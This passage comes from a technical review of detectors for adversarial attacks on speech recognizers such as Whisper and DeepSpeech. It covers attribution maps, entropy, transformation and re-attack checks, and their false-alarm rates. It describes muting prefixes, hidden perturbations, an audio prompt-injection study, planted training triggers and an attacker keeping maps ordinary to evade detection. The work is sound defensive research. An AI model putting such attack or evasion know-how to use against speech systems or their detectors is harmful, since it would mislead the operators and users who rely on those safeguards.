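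With the same rough correction, the segment has about twice as much influence per sample as the speech in failed attacks on the medium model. In those on medium.en, the speech still has slightly more. This agrees with Raina and colleagues' plot of the saliency of each frame in two recordings attacked on medium.en. In the muted recording, saliency is high throughout the segment and drops suddenly when the speech begins. In the other, saliency is higher in the speech.

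The attributions for successful and failed attacks also explain different output tokens. The first token is the end token after a successful attack but something else after a failed one, probably a timestamp, because Whisper's default output starts with one. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects a change of token as well as a change in what the model relies on.

The saliency of 835 is the rate at which the probability changes as the audio samples change. Samples lie between −1 and 1, and the attack keeps those in the segment within 0.02 of zero. If the probability kept changing at this rate, the most damaging adjustment could move it from one to zero by changing a typical sample by only about 0.00001, which is less than one step of 16-bit audio.

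The rate falls as the probability approaches zero, and ordinary disturbances rarely push every sample in the most damaging direction. This is consistent with Wong and Shen's finding that the muting attack still worked after telephone compression. High saliency therefore shows that the attack depends on a finely tuned signal, but not that any small disturbance would break it.

### From a saliency gap to a detector

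These results could lead to a detector that needs only one backward pass per recording, because it examines only the first token. The detector could divide the saliency of the opening 0.64 seconds by that of the rest of the recording and flag the recording if the ratio is high. A threshold of 10 would separate all eight averages for successful attacks from all eight for failed ones.

A detector has to separate attacked recordings from benign ones, but Raina and colleagues give no saliency figures for benign speech. The opening of an ordinary recording may also have high saliency, because the first word usually comes early and a timestamp at the start of the transcript may depend mainly on when the speech begins. If benign recordings often had ratios above 10, the detector would raise frequent false alarms.

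Raina and colleagues prefixed recordings with random noise, which didn't mute Whisper. These recordings would make a useful control, because computing their saliency would show whether the model is sensitive to any burst of noise at the start or only to one that mutes it.

Saliency also varied widely between recordings, which the averages don't show. In successful attacks on the tiny model, the speech had an average saliency of 4.80 with a standard deviation of 49. For medium.en, the average was 123 and the standard deviation was 1,185. Saliency can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that most recordings had low values and a few had very high ones. A ratio test would be most likely to miss those few, and the averages aren't enough to work out how many there were.

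The ratio of average segment saliency to average speech saliency also differs from the average of each recording's ratio. Suppose two attacked recordings both have a segment saliency of 800, but their speech saliencies are 1 and 199. The ratio of the averages is 8, but the individual ratios are 800 and about 4. A threshold of 10 would catch the first recording and miss the second. An evaluation would need to include the ratio for every recording, or at least how many exceed each threshold.

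The threshold would also be specific to one model. In successful attacks, the segment's average saliency was eight times as high for base as for tiny.en, and the ratios varied even more, from 24 to 583. Raina and colleagues leave detection to future research. The saliency gap is a promising signal, but its false-positive rate hasn't been measured.

### The search for newer tests

No direct test of a map-based detector on a speech recognizer appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey from May 2026, lists defenses for speech recognizers, none of which uses attribution maps. They include a classifier trained on MFCCs, preprocessing such as compression and smoothing, and a diffusion model that cleans the signal. Others compare the transcript of a whole recording with transcripts of its parts, or compare the answers of several models.

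The closest recent work on maps of attacked audio concerns detectors of AI-generated songs. Kitłowski and colleagues designed attacks to distort explanations, and on average these attacks made the maps more diffuse for both real and fake songs. Successful muting attacks instead show concentrated saliency, so a single rule about how widely the scores spread is unlikely to catch both kinds of attack. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which processes a spectrogram as a series of patches, was the easiest model to manipulate in this way, so maps that are stable in one type of network may not be stable in another.

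Related evidence comes from audio-language models, which respond to recordings as well as written or spoken instructions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that successful attacks drew more attention to the injected audio. A classifier based on this shift caught 93% of attacks, or 69% when the attacker knew about it.

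## Can the map show where the manipulation lies?

A map-based detector works if adversarial maps differ measurably from benign ones, wherever the high scores fall. For example, the image detector ML-LOO measures how widely the scores spread, using their interquartile range. Shuffling a map's scores to random positions would not change this range, so the detector would give the same result. An analyst who opens a flagged recording usually wants to know which part of the sound the attacker altered. A detector can have an excellent AUC even if the highest scores usually fall elsewhere.

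A map can also highlight the manipulated part of a recording without looking unusual. If an attacker hides noise under a loud vowel, the highest scores may fall on that vowel, but they might have fallen there in the clean recording too.

A researcher needs a known correct answer to test whether an attribution map locates the manipulation. Markert and colleagues point out that there usually isn't one for audio, because nobody knows which features a system should rely on. An attack provides one, since whoever made the perturbation knows where it is and how strong it is at each point. Most experiments that use this idea are on images and music.

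### Photographs with one altered region

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, confined each attack to one region of a photograph. They divided 112 of their own pictures into regions by color and attacked up to ten regions of each picture separately, altering each region until the classifier Inception v3 classified the picture as a wolf spider. This produced 608 attacked images. They then compared saliency, LIME and guided backpropagation (a variant of saliency that drops negative values on the way back through the network) by measuring how much each method's highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the altered region.

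LIME had the best average rank of the three methods, 1.36, ahead of guided backpropagation (2.06) and saliency (2.58). Göpfert and colleagues report that all three found a substantial part of the region and clearly beat random pixels. But the ranks don't measure how much of the region each method found, and the paper gives no average overlap. All three also marked pixels outside the region, which Göpfert and colleagues expected because the untouched part of a photograph can still count toward the wrong label.

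### A singing-voice detector

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) ran the most careful test on audio in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. Their network detects whether somebody is singing in an excerpt of music about 1.6 seconds long, and doesn't transcribe anything. They divided each spectrogram into 20 segments (five time slots by four frequency bands) and scored the segments with LIME. They used 8,192 masked copies per excerpt, which was enough to give stable scores in a preliminary check.

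LIME did well at locating manipulations that an analyst could have spotted on the spectrogram without a map. Praher and colleagues took an excerpt without singing from each of the 16 test songs and drew shapes on its spectrogram until the network classified the excerpt as containing singing. In the examples they show, LIME's three highest-scoring segments matched the drawings.

They then used a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which can spread a faint perturbation over the whole excerpt. In this case, it isn't obvious which parts of the perturbation matter, so they tested LIME's answer directly:

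1. Attack an excerpt until the network gives the wrong label.
2. Use LIME to find the three segments that matter most for that label.
3. Cut the perturbation into the same 20 segments.
4. Add only the three matching pieces to the clean excerpt and check whether the wrong label returns.

The wrong label returned in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of attack. Praher and colleagues also tried every number of segments from one to 20. When they used LIME to choose the segments, they needed almost all 20 to reproduce nearly every wrong label. Choosing the segments where the perturbation was strongest usually worked better, although a defender can't do that without the clean original. They also added the pieces of the perturbation from every segment with a positive LIME score, and compared the result with adding the same number of pieces chosen by strength.

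| Change of label | Attack computed on | LIME's top three | All positive LIME scores | Same number, by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singing to singing | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing to singing | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to no singing | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to no singing | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

A perturbation spread over 20 segments may be an unfair target for a method that picks out three, so Praher and colleagues kept only the strongest piece of each perturbation and used the excerpts in which this piece alone changed the label. LIME ranked the altered segment first in fewer than half of these excerpts. A random guess would be right one time in 20, so LIME could be far better than chance and still send an analyst to the wrong segment more often than not. When three or five segments were altered, it rarely found them all.

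LIME also reports a fidelity score, which measures how well its linear model reproduces the network's outputs on the masked copies. The score was little help in deciding which maps to trust, because it was on average only slightly higher when LIME identified the altered segment than when it selected another one, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

### Why the top segment can be the wrong one

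Praher and colleagues conclude that LIME doesn't reliably find the features most relevant to a prediction. At least some of the failures have a milder explanation. LIME hides a whole segment at a time, so its score measures the combined contribution of the music and the perturbation, while the analyst wants to know what the perturbation alone contributes.

In an invented example, the network adds the contributions of an excerpt's two segments and reports singing if the total exceeds 0.51, the threshold Praher and colleagues used.

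| | From the music | From the perturbation | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Segment B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The clean excerpt scores 0.45, so the network correctly reports no singing. The attack raises the score to 0.70. LIME ranks segment A first, perhaps because it contains a guitar that sounds a little like a voice. But adding only B's piece of the perturbation to the clean excerpt raises the score to 0.65, which changes the label, while adding only A's piece raises it to 0.50, which isn't enough. An analyst looking for the manipulation would therefore start with the wrong segment, even though LIME explains the network's decision correctly and its linear model fits this network perfectly, giving a fidelity of 1.

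The example also suggests why the drawings were easier to find. If a drawn shape supplies nearly all the evidence for singing, the music contributes little, and the two rankings agree. But real networks don't simply add up segments, and nobody has measured how many of LIME's misses have this cause. Separating the music's contribution from the alteration's would require replacing the altered segment with the clean one, which a defender doesn't have.

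### More methods, but on images

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) is a journal article that extends the Linz group's work. The audio part again tests only LIME on the singing-voice detector, and its top-three figures of 32% and 41% match the earlier results for spectrogram attacks. The article adds the number of excerpts behind the localized tests: 52 with one altered segment, 146 with three and 215 with five.

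For the image part, which is new, Hoedt and colleagues compared 13 methods on five classifiers, using about 5,000 photographs. They averaged the pixel scores within each segment to compare gradient-based methods fairly with LIME. The table shows how often the perturbation in the top three segments was enough to change the label. The first four columns of results use segments that follow the colors and shapes in the picture, and the last uses a grid of 16 squares.

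| Classifier | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LIME, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 69% | 60% | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| VGG16 | 55% | 49% | 41% | 41% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 36% | 27% | 27% | 18% |
| DenseNet161 | 38% | 19% | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Inception v3 | 41% | 28% | 27% | 28% | 15% |

LIME has a large lead when the segments follow the contents of the picture, but the lead mostly disappears when they are squares. With squares on ResNet-50, for example, saliency reaches 15% and LIME 18%. Some of the difference between the two kinds of segment comes from their size, because the algorithm that follows the picture produced only about 11 segments per image, so the top three cover more of it. Spectrograms have no equally obvious objects for segments to follow, and Praher and colleagues used rectangles.

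The rates are highest for AlexNet, the least accurate of the five classifiers. However, the attacks on AlexNet could also change each pixel by twice as much, so its lower accuracy may not explain the higher rates. If it does, the maps might be less useful for large, accurate speech recognizers. Averaging maps over 25 noisy copies of the image gave mixed results. It raised the rate for saliency on ResNet-50 from 27% to 34% but lowered the rate for guided backpropagation on DenseNet161 from 19% to 14%.

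On images, unlike on audio, all the methods did about as well as choosing segments by perturbation strength, or slightly better. LIME's poor results against that baseline on audio may therefore be specific to the singing-voice detector or to how the researchers divided its spectrograms. The localized test was discouraging for images too. When Hoedt and colleagues altered a single segment, every method they tried on Inception v3 missed it more than half the time.

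### Finding a spoken sound

Wu and colleagues got a much better result on benign speech, with a Kaldi system that recognizes phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, instead of words. They used recordings of one sentence that all 630 speakers read aloud in TIMIT, a collection in which linguists have marked where each phoneme begins and ends. For each phoneme in the output, they silenced parts of the recording, checked whether the phoneme changed, and fitted LIME to the results.

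Plain LIME, which silences segments anywhere in the sentence, ranked the true segment in its top three 62% of the time. A second version silences only segments within a short window that slides along the recording. This raised the figure to 76%, because a phoneme depends mostly on nearby sound and silencing a distant word provides little information. The third version, LIME-TS, also slides a window but replaces the linguists' segments with equal 70-millisecond slices. It reached 96%, or 86% counting only its top slice.

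The scoring probably helped LIME-TS. Nearly 40% of phonemes overlapped more than one slice, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted a hit if any of those slices ranked high enough. This made little difference to a random ranking, which had a hit in its top three 12% of the time with slices and 9% with the linguists' segments. It could matter more for a method that already points to roughly the right place. Even so, LIME-TS's 96% is far above chance.

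Finding a phoneme in benign speech is easier than finding a perturbation. Most of the evidence for a spoken "d" is at the moment when the person says it, so silencing that moment removes it. A perturbation can be spread over the whole recording and overlap with real speech throughout, so silencing a slice removes both. The two tests also have different right answers. Suppose an attack turns "good" into "dead" and the map for the final "d" marks the end of the word. This would count as a hit in the phoneme test, but an analyst would learn only when the recognizer detected the "d", not which sound the attacker changed.

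Maps of ordinary mistakes showed the error's location less clearly. The phoneme system often misrecognized an "er" near the start of the sentence as "uw". In women's speech, the segments that most often ranked highest for this error came just after the misrecognized sound. The recognizer may have used those neighboring sounds, but an analyst using the map to locate the error would have looked slightly too late in the recording.

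Whole words are harder still, because a recognizer can choose a word partly from its context, so there is no agreed piece of audio that the map should highlight. Wu's (2025) Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, includes both the phoneme study and larger experiments on DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's service. In the latter, Wu started with LIME's top-ranked slice and added more until the recognizer produced a transcript close enough in meaning to the original. On TIMIT, this took 44% of the slices for Google and 76% for both DeepSpeech and Sphinx, far too many to identify a particular spot.

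Wu also checked how well explanations for different recognizers agreed. For LIME on TIMIT, 82% of the slices in Google's explanations apparently also appeared in DeepSpeech's. But DeepSpeech's explanations covered 76% of all slices, so random slices would have matched about as often. The thesis has a chapter on making adversarial audio, but the explanation experiments all use unaltered recordings.

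LEAF-X, the attention-based method, located words better than LIME on both Whisper and Canary-Qwen, a recognizer that joins a speech encoder to a language model. On TED talks transcribed by Canary-Qwen, Ranjan and colleagues measured overlap with the spoken word and reported scores of 0.70 for LEAF-X, 0.55 for SHAP and 0.52 for LIME. They rescaled the scores, so 0.70 doesn't mean an overlap of 70%. As in the phoneme study, the methods were scored against the position of the spoken word in benign speech.

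### What a reviewer can infer

The clearest measurement for speech recognition with a known manipulation comes from the muting attack on Whisper, where saliency was concentrated in the added segment. The results of Wu and of Ranjan and colleagues cover speech recognition without attacks, and the Linz group attacked a network that made a yes-or-no decision about music.

High attribution scores on a stretch without speech, such as a burst of noise before the first word, give a reviewer good reason to investigate. Transcribing the recording again without that stretch can then give much stronger evidence than the map alone. When the noise runs through the whole recording, asking where the manipulation lies makes little sense, because the attacker changed every part.

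A passage with a low score may still contain a perturbation. LIME often ranked an untouched segment first even when only one segment was perturbed. Removing the marked parts may not correct the transcript either. Praher and colleagues tested whether the perturbation in those parts was enough to cause the error, not whether removing it would fix the error. In the two-segment example, removing the perturbation from the top-ranked segment would leave a score of 0.65, and the label would still be wrong.

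Fine detail in an attribution map is especially suspect because it can differ between nearly identical speech classifiers. Masking whole words reduced this disagreement in some of Shen and colleagues' tasks, but averaging a fine-grained map's scores over each word did not bring the same improvement. A reviewer who wants to know which words matter should therefore ask for a map made by masking whole words, rather than average the scores of a detailed one.

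The highlighted region could even be a decoy. One of the attacks that Kitłowski and colleagues tried on detectors of AI-generated songs aims to move the highest attribution scores to an irrelevant region chosen in advance.

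## Does the map reveal more than simpler checks?

A detector computes an attribution map from the recording and the network, so the map can't contain information that isn't already in them. It can still help if it makes an attack easier for a simple rule or classifier to spot, but the evidence for this from DeepSpeech is weak. Adversarial inputs had larger attribution scores in the highest MFCCs and in the silent opening frames. However, the MFCCs are the network's own input, and a detector can measure the energy of a silent frame directly. If direct measurements catch the same attacks, the detector doesn't need a map.

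Researchers have built several detectors for attacked speech that don't use maps. These are the methods that a map-based detector would have to beat.

### Noise in the quiet parts

Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, built a detector called MEH-FEST that looks only at the sound. The task was speaker verification (checking a speaker's identity). The attack, FAKEBOB, alters an impostor's recording a little at a time until the system accepts it, and needs only the system's scores. MEH-FEST works as follows:

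1. Cut the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, with a new one every 10 milliseconds.
2. Add up the energy between 7 and 8 kHz in each window.
3. Keep the lowest of these sums.
4. Flag the recording if that value is above a threshold.

In symbols, the detector computes

$$E=\min_m\sum_{k\ge k_0}|S[k,m]|^2$$

where $S[k,m]$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in window $m$, and $k_0$ stands for 7 kHz. Speech has little energy at such high frequencies, especially in pauses, so the minimum usually finds a pause by itself. In Chen's example, the lowest value was 0.0000077 before the attack and 0.0019 after it, about 250 times as high.

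Chen set the threshold at three standard deviations above the mean for 480 benign recordings. The detector flagged none of another 120 benign recordings. For one type of verification system, it missed one of 1,872 attacked recordings (0.053%), and that recording had not fooled the system. It missed none for a second type.

The false-positive rate was 0%, but the highest value among the 120 benign recordings was 0.000151, just under the threshold of 0.000152. Even without that near miss, zero false alarms in 120 recordings would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The check also depends on the recording equipment. A traditional telephone line carries almost nothing above 4 kHz, so there would be nothing to measure, and a microphone with a constant hiss could set off the alarm every time.

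According to Chen's analysis, MEH-FEST should work when the noise in the pauses has a standard deviation above about 0.00027, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations peaked at about one thirty-fifth of the speech's peak, or about 0.014 in a recording that peaks at 0.5. If such noise extends into the pauses and the top frequencies, MEH-FEST should catch it without access to the recognizer. Chen didn't test attacks on speech recognizers, so this is only a prediction.

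A later test gives some reason for caution. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) tested MEH-FEST against several attacks on speaker recognition. Its AUC was at least 0.98 for FAKEBOB but only 0.69 to 0.86 for FGSM, PGD and C&W. (The table labels rival methods only by number, so these figures come from the one column that fits what the text says about MEH-FEST.) Their own detector adds a little random noise to the recording, measures how much the network's neuron outputs change, and gives these changes to a small classifier. This detector's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.997, including about 0.95 to 0.96 for FAKEBOB, which wasn't in its training data.

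### How sure the recognizer is

Other detectors look at the recognizer's output. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, start from the idea that an attack leaves the recognizer less certain. At every step, the recognizer gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. DistriBlock describes these probabilities with a few statistics, one of which is the average entropy over the $T$ steps of a recording:

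$$\bar H=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(-\sum_i p_t(i)\log p_t(i)\Bigr)$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a confident step with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. A less confident step with 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94, although the recognizer would choose the same token. The detector fits a bell curve to the entropy values from benign recordings, so it needs no examples of attacks. It flags any recording whose value would be very unlikely under that curve.

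The researchers tried 24 scores of this kind, including some that compare the probabilities at one step with those at the next. To their surprise, the best was the median token probability at each step, averaged over the recording. This probably works because the median is close to zero when the recognizer gives one token almost all the probability, and rises when some of that probability spreads to many other tokens. Average entropy did about as well.

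The detector was tested on seven recognizers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 benign and 100 attacked recordings for each. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the median-based score had an average AUC of 0.989, and 0.970 when the benign recordings had background noise. With thresholds meant to keep false positives at or below 1%, average accuracy was 91.6%, which corresponds to catching roughly 84% of attacks.

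DistriBlock is much weaker on untargeted attacks. Its average AUC was 0.87 for PGD and only 0.60 for a genetic attack, which finds its perturbation by trial and error and changes relatively few words. With thresholds meant to catch at least half of the attacks, DistriBlock wrongly flagged an average of 49% of benign recordings across three untargeted attacks.

Saliency maps of a probability also tend to be stronger when the recognizer is less sure, so uncertainty could explain some of the increase in DeepSpeech's attribution scores under attack. DistriBlock measures that uncertainty from the recognizer's output, without a backward pass. A study of map-based detection would have to rule out this explanation, for example by comparing benign and adversarial frames in which the recognizer was equally confident.

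### Whether the transcript survives a small change

A third group of detectors disturbs the recording and checks how the recognizer reacts. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as it is and once after a transformation $g$. They flag it if the two transcripts differ too much:

$$\frac{\text{edit distance}\bigl(C(x),\,C(g(x))\bigr)}{\text{length of the longer transcript}}>t$$

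$C(x)$ is the transcript of recording $x$, and the edit distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other. If somebody really said "good morning", the recognizer should still output something close to it after the transformation. If a finely tuned perturbation produced the transcript "delete all data", the recognizer will probably output something quite different after the transformation.

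The researchers tried five transformations. Three are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, reducing the sampling rate and restoring it, and turning down very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compressed description, either a Mel spectrogram or the settings of a mathematical model of the vocal tract. On 100 Common Voice recordings, all five detected Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech with an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. For an untargeted perturbation that works on any recording, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.97. These AUCs are slightly inflated because the researchers tuned most of the transformations by how well they detected Carlini and Wagner's attack.

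Qin and colleagues' masked attack on Lingvo was even easier to detect, with an AUC of 1.00 for every transformation. WaveGuard relies on the false transcript changing when the audio is transformed, so unlike a search for unusual scores in silent frames, it doesn't depend on where the noise is.

A defender can also test how fragile an input is by attacking it again. Suppose a recording of "no" lies 2 units from the boundary with "yes". An attack that stops just past the boundary moves it 2.05 units. The defender then has to move the altered recording only 0.05 units to change the answer again, whereas a benign recording of "yes" would usually have to be moved much farther.

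Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, built a detector on this idea for a version of DeepSpeech that recognized single spoken words. They attacked every incoming recording, described the resulting change in the samples and MFCCs with six numbers, and used a decision tree to classify the recording from those numbers. On ten words such as "left", "stop" and "yes", the best accuracy was 99.85%, with 99.8% of benign recordings and 99.9% of adversarial ones classified correctly.

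Three features made the test easier. The recognizer had only ten possible answers, and the training and test data contained the same two attacks. The researchers also altered each of 1,750 recordings to make the recognizer output each of the nine other words, then split the data at random, so versions of the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy depended on the attacks and classifier, falling to 94.2% for one combination.

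Defenders have also used re-attacks to recover the correct answer, and one study has compared this with an explanation method, mainly on images. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) keep attacking an image that a detector has already flagged until its label changes. For untargeted attacks, the new label was correct in 91% to 100% of cases. An older approach uses an explanation method to find the important regions, then changes or removes them. Morimoto and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on the type of attack and that re-attacking was more consistent. They expected re-attacking to work less well on attacks that push the input far past the decision boundary.

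Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, come closest to using a map. They compute the gradient of the recognizer's loss. The loss measures how badly the audio fits the transcript the recognizer just produced. A saliency map would show where this gradient is large, but they use the gradient as a direction. They take one step forward and one back along it, then do the same along a random direction at right angles to it. After each of the four steps, they record how much the loss and the transcript changed.

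This gives eight numbers for each recording. Zong and colleagues learned the normal range of these numbers from benign recordings alone, then tested the detector on two recognizers with 150 recordings of each kind.

| Recordings | Flagged, DeepSpeech | Flagged, DeepSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted attacks, many steps | 80% | 86% |
| Untargeted attacks, one step (FGSM) | 57% | 22% |
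| Benign, transcribed correctly | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Benign, transcribed with errors | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Benign, with added noise | 6.0% | 5.3% |

The gradient was useful here even though no one examined which parts of the recording it highlighted. Anyone proposing a map-based detector that uses the same gradient would therefore need to show that the map's pattern adds information beyond these eight numbers.

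These checks also differ in the access and computation they need. The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Check | What it needs | Extra work per recording |
|---|---|---|
| MEH-FEST | The recording | About 3.4 milliseconds |
| DistriBlock | Token probabilities | About 20 milliseconds |
| WaveGuard | Transcripts | A second transcription, plus 0.001 to 0.8 seconds for the transformation |
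| Decision-boundary patterns | The network's internals | One backward pass and four more transcriptions |
| Re-attacking | The network's internals or its scores | A complete attack |

MEH-FEST and WaveGuard would also work for a customer of another company's speech service, with far fewer transcriptions than a masking-based map.

### Four detectors on the same recordings

The most useful recent comparison is the 2026 study in which Pizarro and colleagues introduced detection by changing numerical precision. They tested their method against DistriBlock and two older detectors, temporal dependency and noise flooding, on the same LibriSpeech recordings. Temporal dependency transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Noise flooding measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript.

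The test used 200 benign recordings and 200 attacked ones, 100 made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100 with masked noise. The researchers trained three versions of each recognizer, and the table gives the range of AUCs across them.

| Recognizer | DistriBlock | Changing precision | Temporal dependency | Noise flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 0.99 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.87–0.89 |
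| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0.96–0.97 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.97 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Whisper | 0.94–0.99 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.85–0.91 |

DistriBlock was best or tied for best on nine of the twelve models. A new detector on Whisper would have to beat its AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, which it reaches with almost no extra computation. Changing the precision was also fast, taking 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 for noise flooding. Temporal dependency failed on recordings of only one or two words, the length of many voice commands, so the researchers had to leave those recordings out.

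Combining two signals gave still better results. On German recordings from Common Voice, DistriBlock alone had an AUC of 0.95 or 0.96, and changing the precision gave 0.86 to 0.94. A detector that used both average entropy and the disagreement between precisions reached 0.98 or 0.99. A score from an attribution map could be added in the same way. It wouldn't have to be the best signal on its own, as long as it caught attacks that the others missed.

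Ranking the methods by their best figures would be meaningless, because the researchers used different recordings, recognizers, attacks and measures. Those figures are 98% accuracy for the student's map-based detector, 99.85% for re-attacking and an AUC of 1.00 for WaveGuard. A single detector's results can vary more than these figures do. In the 2026 comparison, temporal dependency had an AUC of 0.96 on one version of Whisper and 0.81 on one of the recurrent recognizers, and MEH-FEST's AUC fell from about 0.98 to 0.69 when the attack changed.

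### False alarms

The number of false alarms for each true one depends on the detection rate $d$, the false-positive rate $f$ and the share $\pi$ of inputs that are attacks:

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi}$$

Suppose the student's 98% accuracy meant catching 98% of attacks and wrongly flagging 2% of benign inputs, and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, it would catch 98 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 19,998 of the 999,900 benign inputs, or about 204 false alarms for every attack caught. At the rates Worzyk and colleagues report, the ratio would still be about 20 to 1.

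To reduce false alarms to one per true alarm, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing a rate that low takes about 30,000 benign recordings with no false alarms, and none of the tests on speech recognizers described here is that large.

A map might be more useful as a second check. Suppose a simple detector and a map-based one each catch 98% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of benign inputs, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag an input would catch 96% of attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, there would be about four false alarms for each true one. The defender would compute maps only for the inputs that the simple detector flags, which is about 2% of the traffic. In practice, the benefit would probably be smaller because the errors aren't likely to be independent. A noisy recording, for example, can mislead both detectors.

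The false-positive rate also depends on which benign recordings are in the test. For DeepSpeech2, Zong and colleagues' detector flagged 8% of the benign recordings that the recognizer transcribed incorrectly and 1.3% of those it transcribed correctly. In the 2026 comparison, one of the wav2vec 2.0 recognizers made at least one mistake in 26% of the clean recordings and 40% of the harder ones. If DeepSpeech2 made mistakes in 40% of a service's recordings, the detector's overall false-positive rate would be about 4%, while a test that used only correctly transcribed speech would give 1.3%.

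Maps can cause another kind of false alarm, because they can change a lot while the output stays correct. In *Time Shuffle* (AAAI 2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues cut recordings into pieces and shuffled the pieces. They report that models for speech recognition, speaker verification and keyword spotting kept 83.7% of their original accuracy on average. In their examples, the regions with high SHAP scores moved even though the models still answered correctly. For the keyword "bird", the highest scores moved from the "br" and the vowel to the vowel and the "d", and the model still identified the word with 97% confidence.

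The result for speech recognizers is weaker than the average. Deng and colleagues shuffled pieces only within each speech sound, because shuffling whole words or syllables would change what is said in the recording. With three pieces per sound, the recognizers kept between 54% and 81% of their accuracy. Even for the recognizer that kept 81%, the word error rate rose from 2% to 20%.

The study shows only one SHAP example per task and doesn't measure how far the scores usually moved. Some movement is expected, because when a sound moves in time, its scores move with it. People don't speak with shuffled sounds, so the study doesn't show how often maps shift in ordinary use. But in the speech recognition example, the map changed clearly while the transcript stayed perfect, so a detector that treats any such shift as a sign of attack would have raised a false alarm.

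### A fair comparison

To find out whether maps add anything, a researcher would have to compare them with simpler signals under the same conditions. The experiment could train the same type of classifier four times, each time with different information about the same recordings:

- MFCCs and the energy of each frame, including the quietest ones
- the recognizer's token probabilities
- attribution maps
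- token probabilities and maps together

The first three versions should get the same number of values per recording, so that none has an advantage from having more data. The first version is especially important for LRP and other methods whose scores depend on how large the input values are, because their maps partly copy the recording and a classifier might do well by detecting noise in that copy.

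The benign recordings should include background noise, cheap microphones, different accents, very short commands, speech that the recognizer gets wrong, and people actually saying the attackers' target phrases. There should be tens of thousands of these recordings, which is feasible because they are much easier to obtain than attacked ones. Ideally, no speaker would appear in both the training and test data.

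At least one type of attack should appear only in the test. For example, the training data could include Carlini and Wagner's attack but leave out masked noise and a muting prefix. The researcher should report the detection rate for each attack. They should also run WaveGuard and the decision-boundary method on the same recordings, since these methods need no map and do well on targeted attacks.

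Each version should get its own threshold, set on separate benign recordings to give the same low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The fourth version is a more direct test of whether maps reveal more, although a higher detection rate for maps alone would also be a good result. Suppose token probabilities catch 900 of 1,000 attacks and maps catch 800. If all 800 are among the 900, the maps add nothing. If the maps also catch 80 of the 100 attacks that the probabilities missed, they could be well worth computing, provided the combined detector still finds most of those 80 at the same false-positive rate.

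## Which manipulations would a map-based detector miss?

A map-based detector can only detect manipulations that change how the recognizer uses the sound. A cloned voice saying "delete all data" doesn't change this. The recognizer transcribes it correctly, and the map should look like the map for anyone else saying those words. Other manipulations would normally alter the map, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to keep it ordinary. Researchers have done this repeatedly with images, but the evidence from text and audio is more mixed.

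### Coverage by kind of manipulation

Where the last column gives only indirect evidence, a direct test may still exist.

| Manipulation | Should the map look unusual? | Why | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole recording | Often | It adds signal in the pauses and supports letters that nobody said | Larger scores on DeepSpeech, and up to 98% accuracy in a student project |
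| Noise hidden under loud speech | Less clearly (inference) | It mostly avoids the pauses, and loud speech tends to score highly anyway | Markert and colleagues made such attacks but gave no separate map results |
| Short added segment | Yes, while the attack works | The output depends on the segment | Whisper's saliency during muting attacks, without figures for benign speech |
| Attack transferred from another model | Unclear (inference) | It may change the sound more but leave the recognizer less hesitant | One example from speaker recognition |
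| Command that people can't hear or understand | Probably not (inference) | The recognizer finds its usual cues | Kaldi's use of inaudible sound, measured without maps |
| Synthetic or replayed speech | No (inference) | The transcript matches the sound | Maps of fake-speech detectors, not of recognizers |
| Trigger planted in training | Often, unless the attacker trained the model to hide it | The model has learned to rely on the trigger | Maps of image classifiers |

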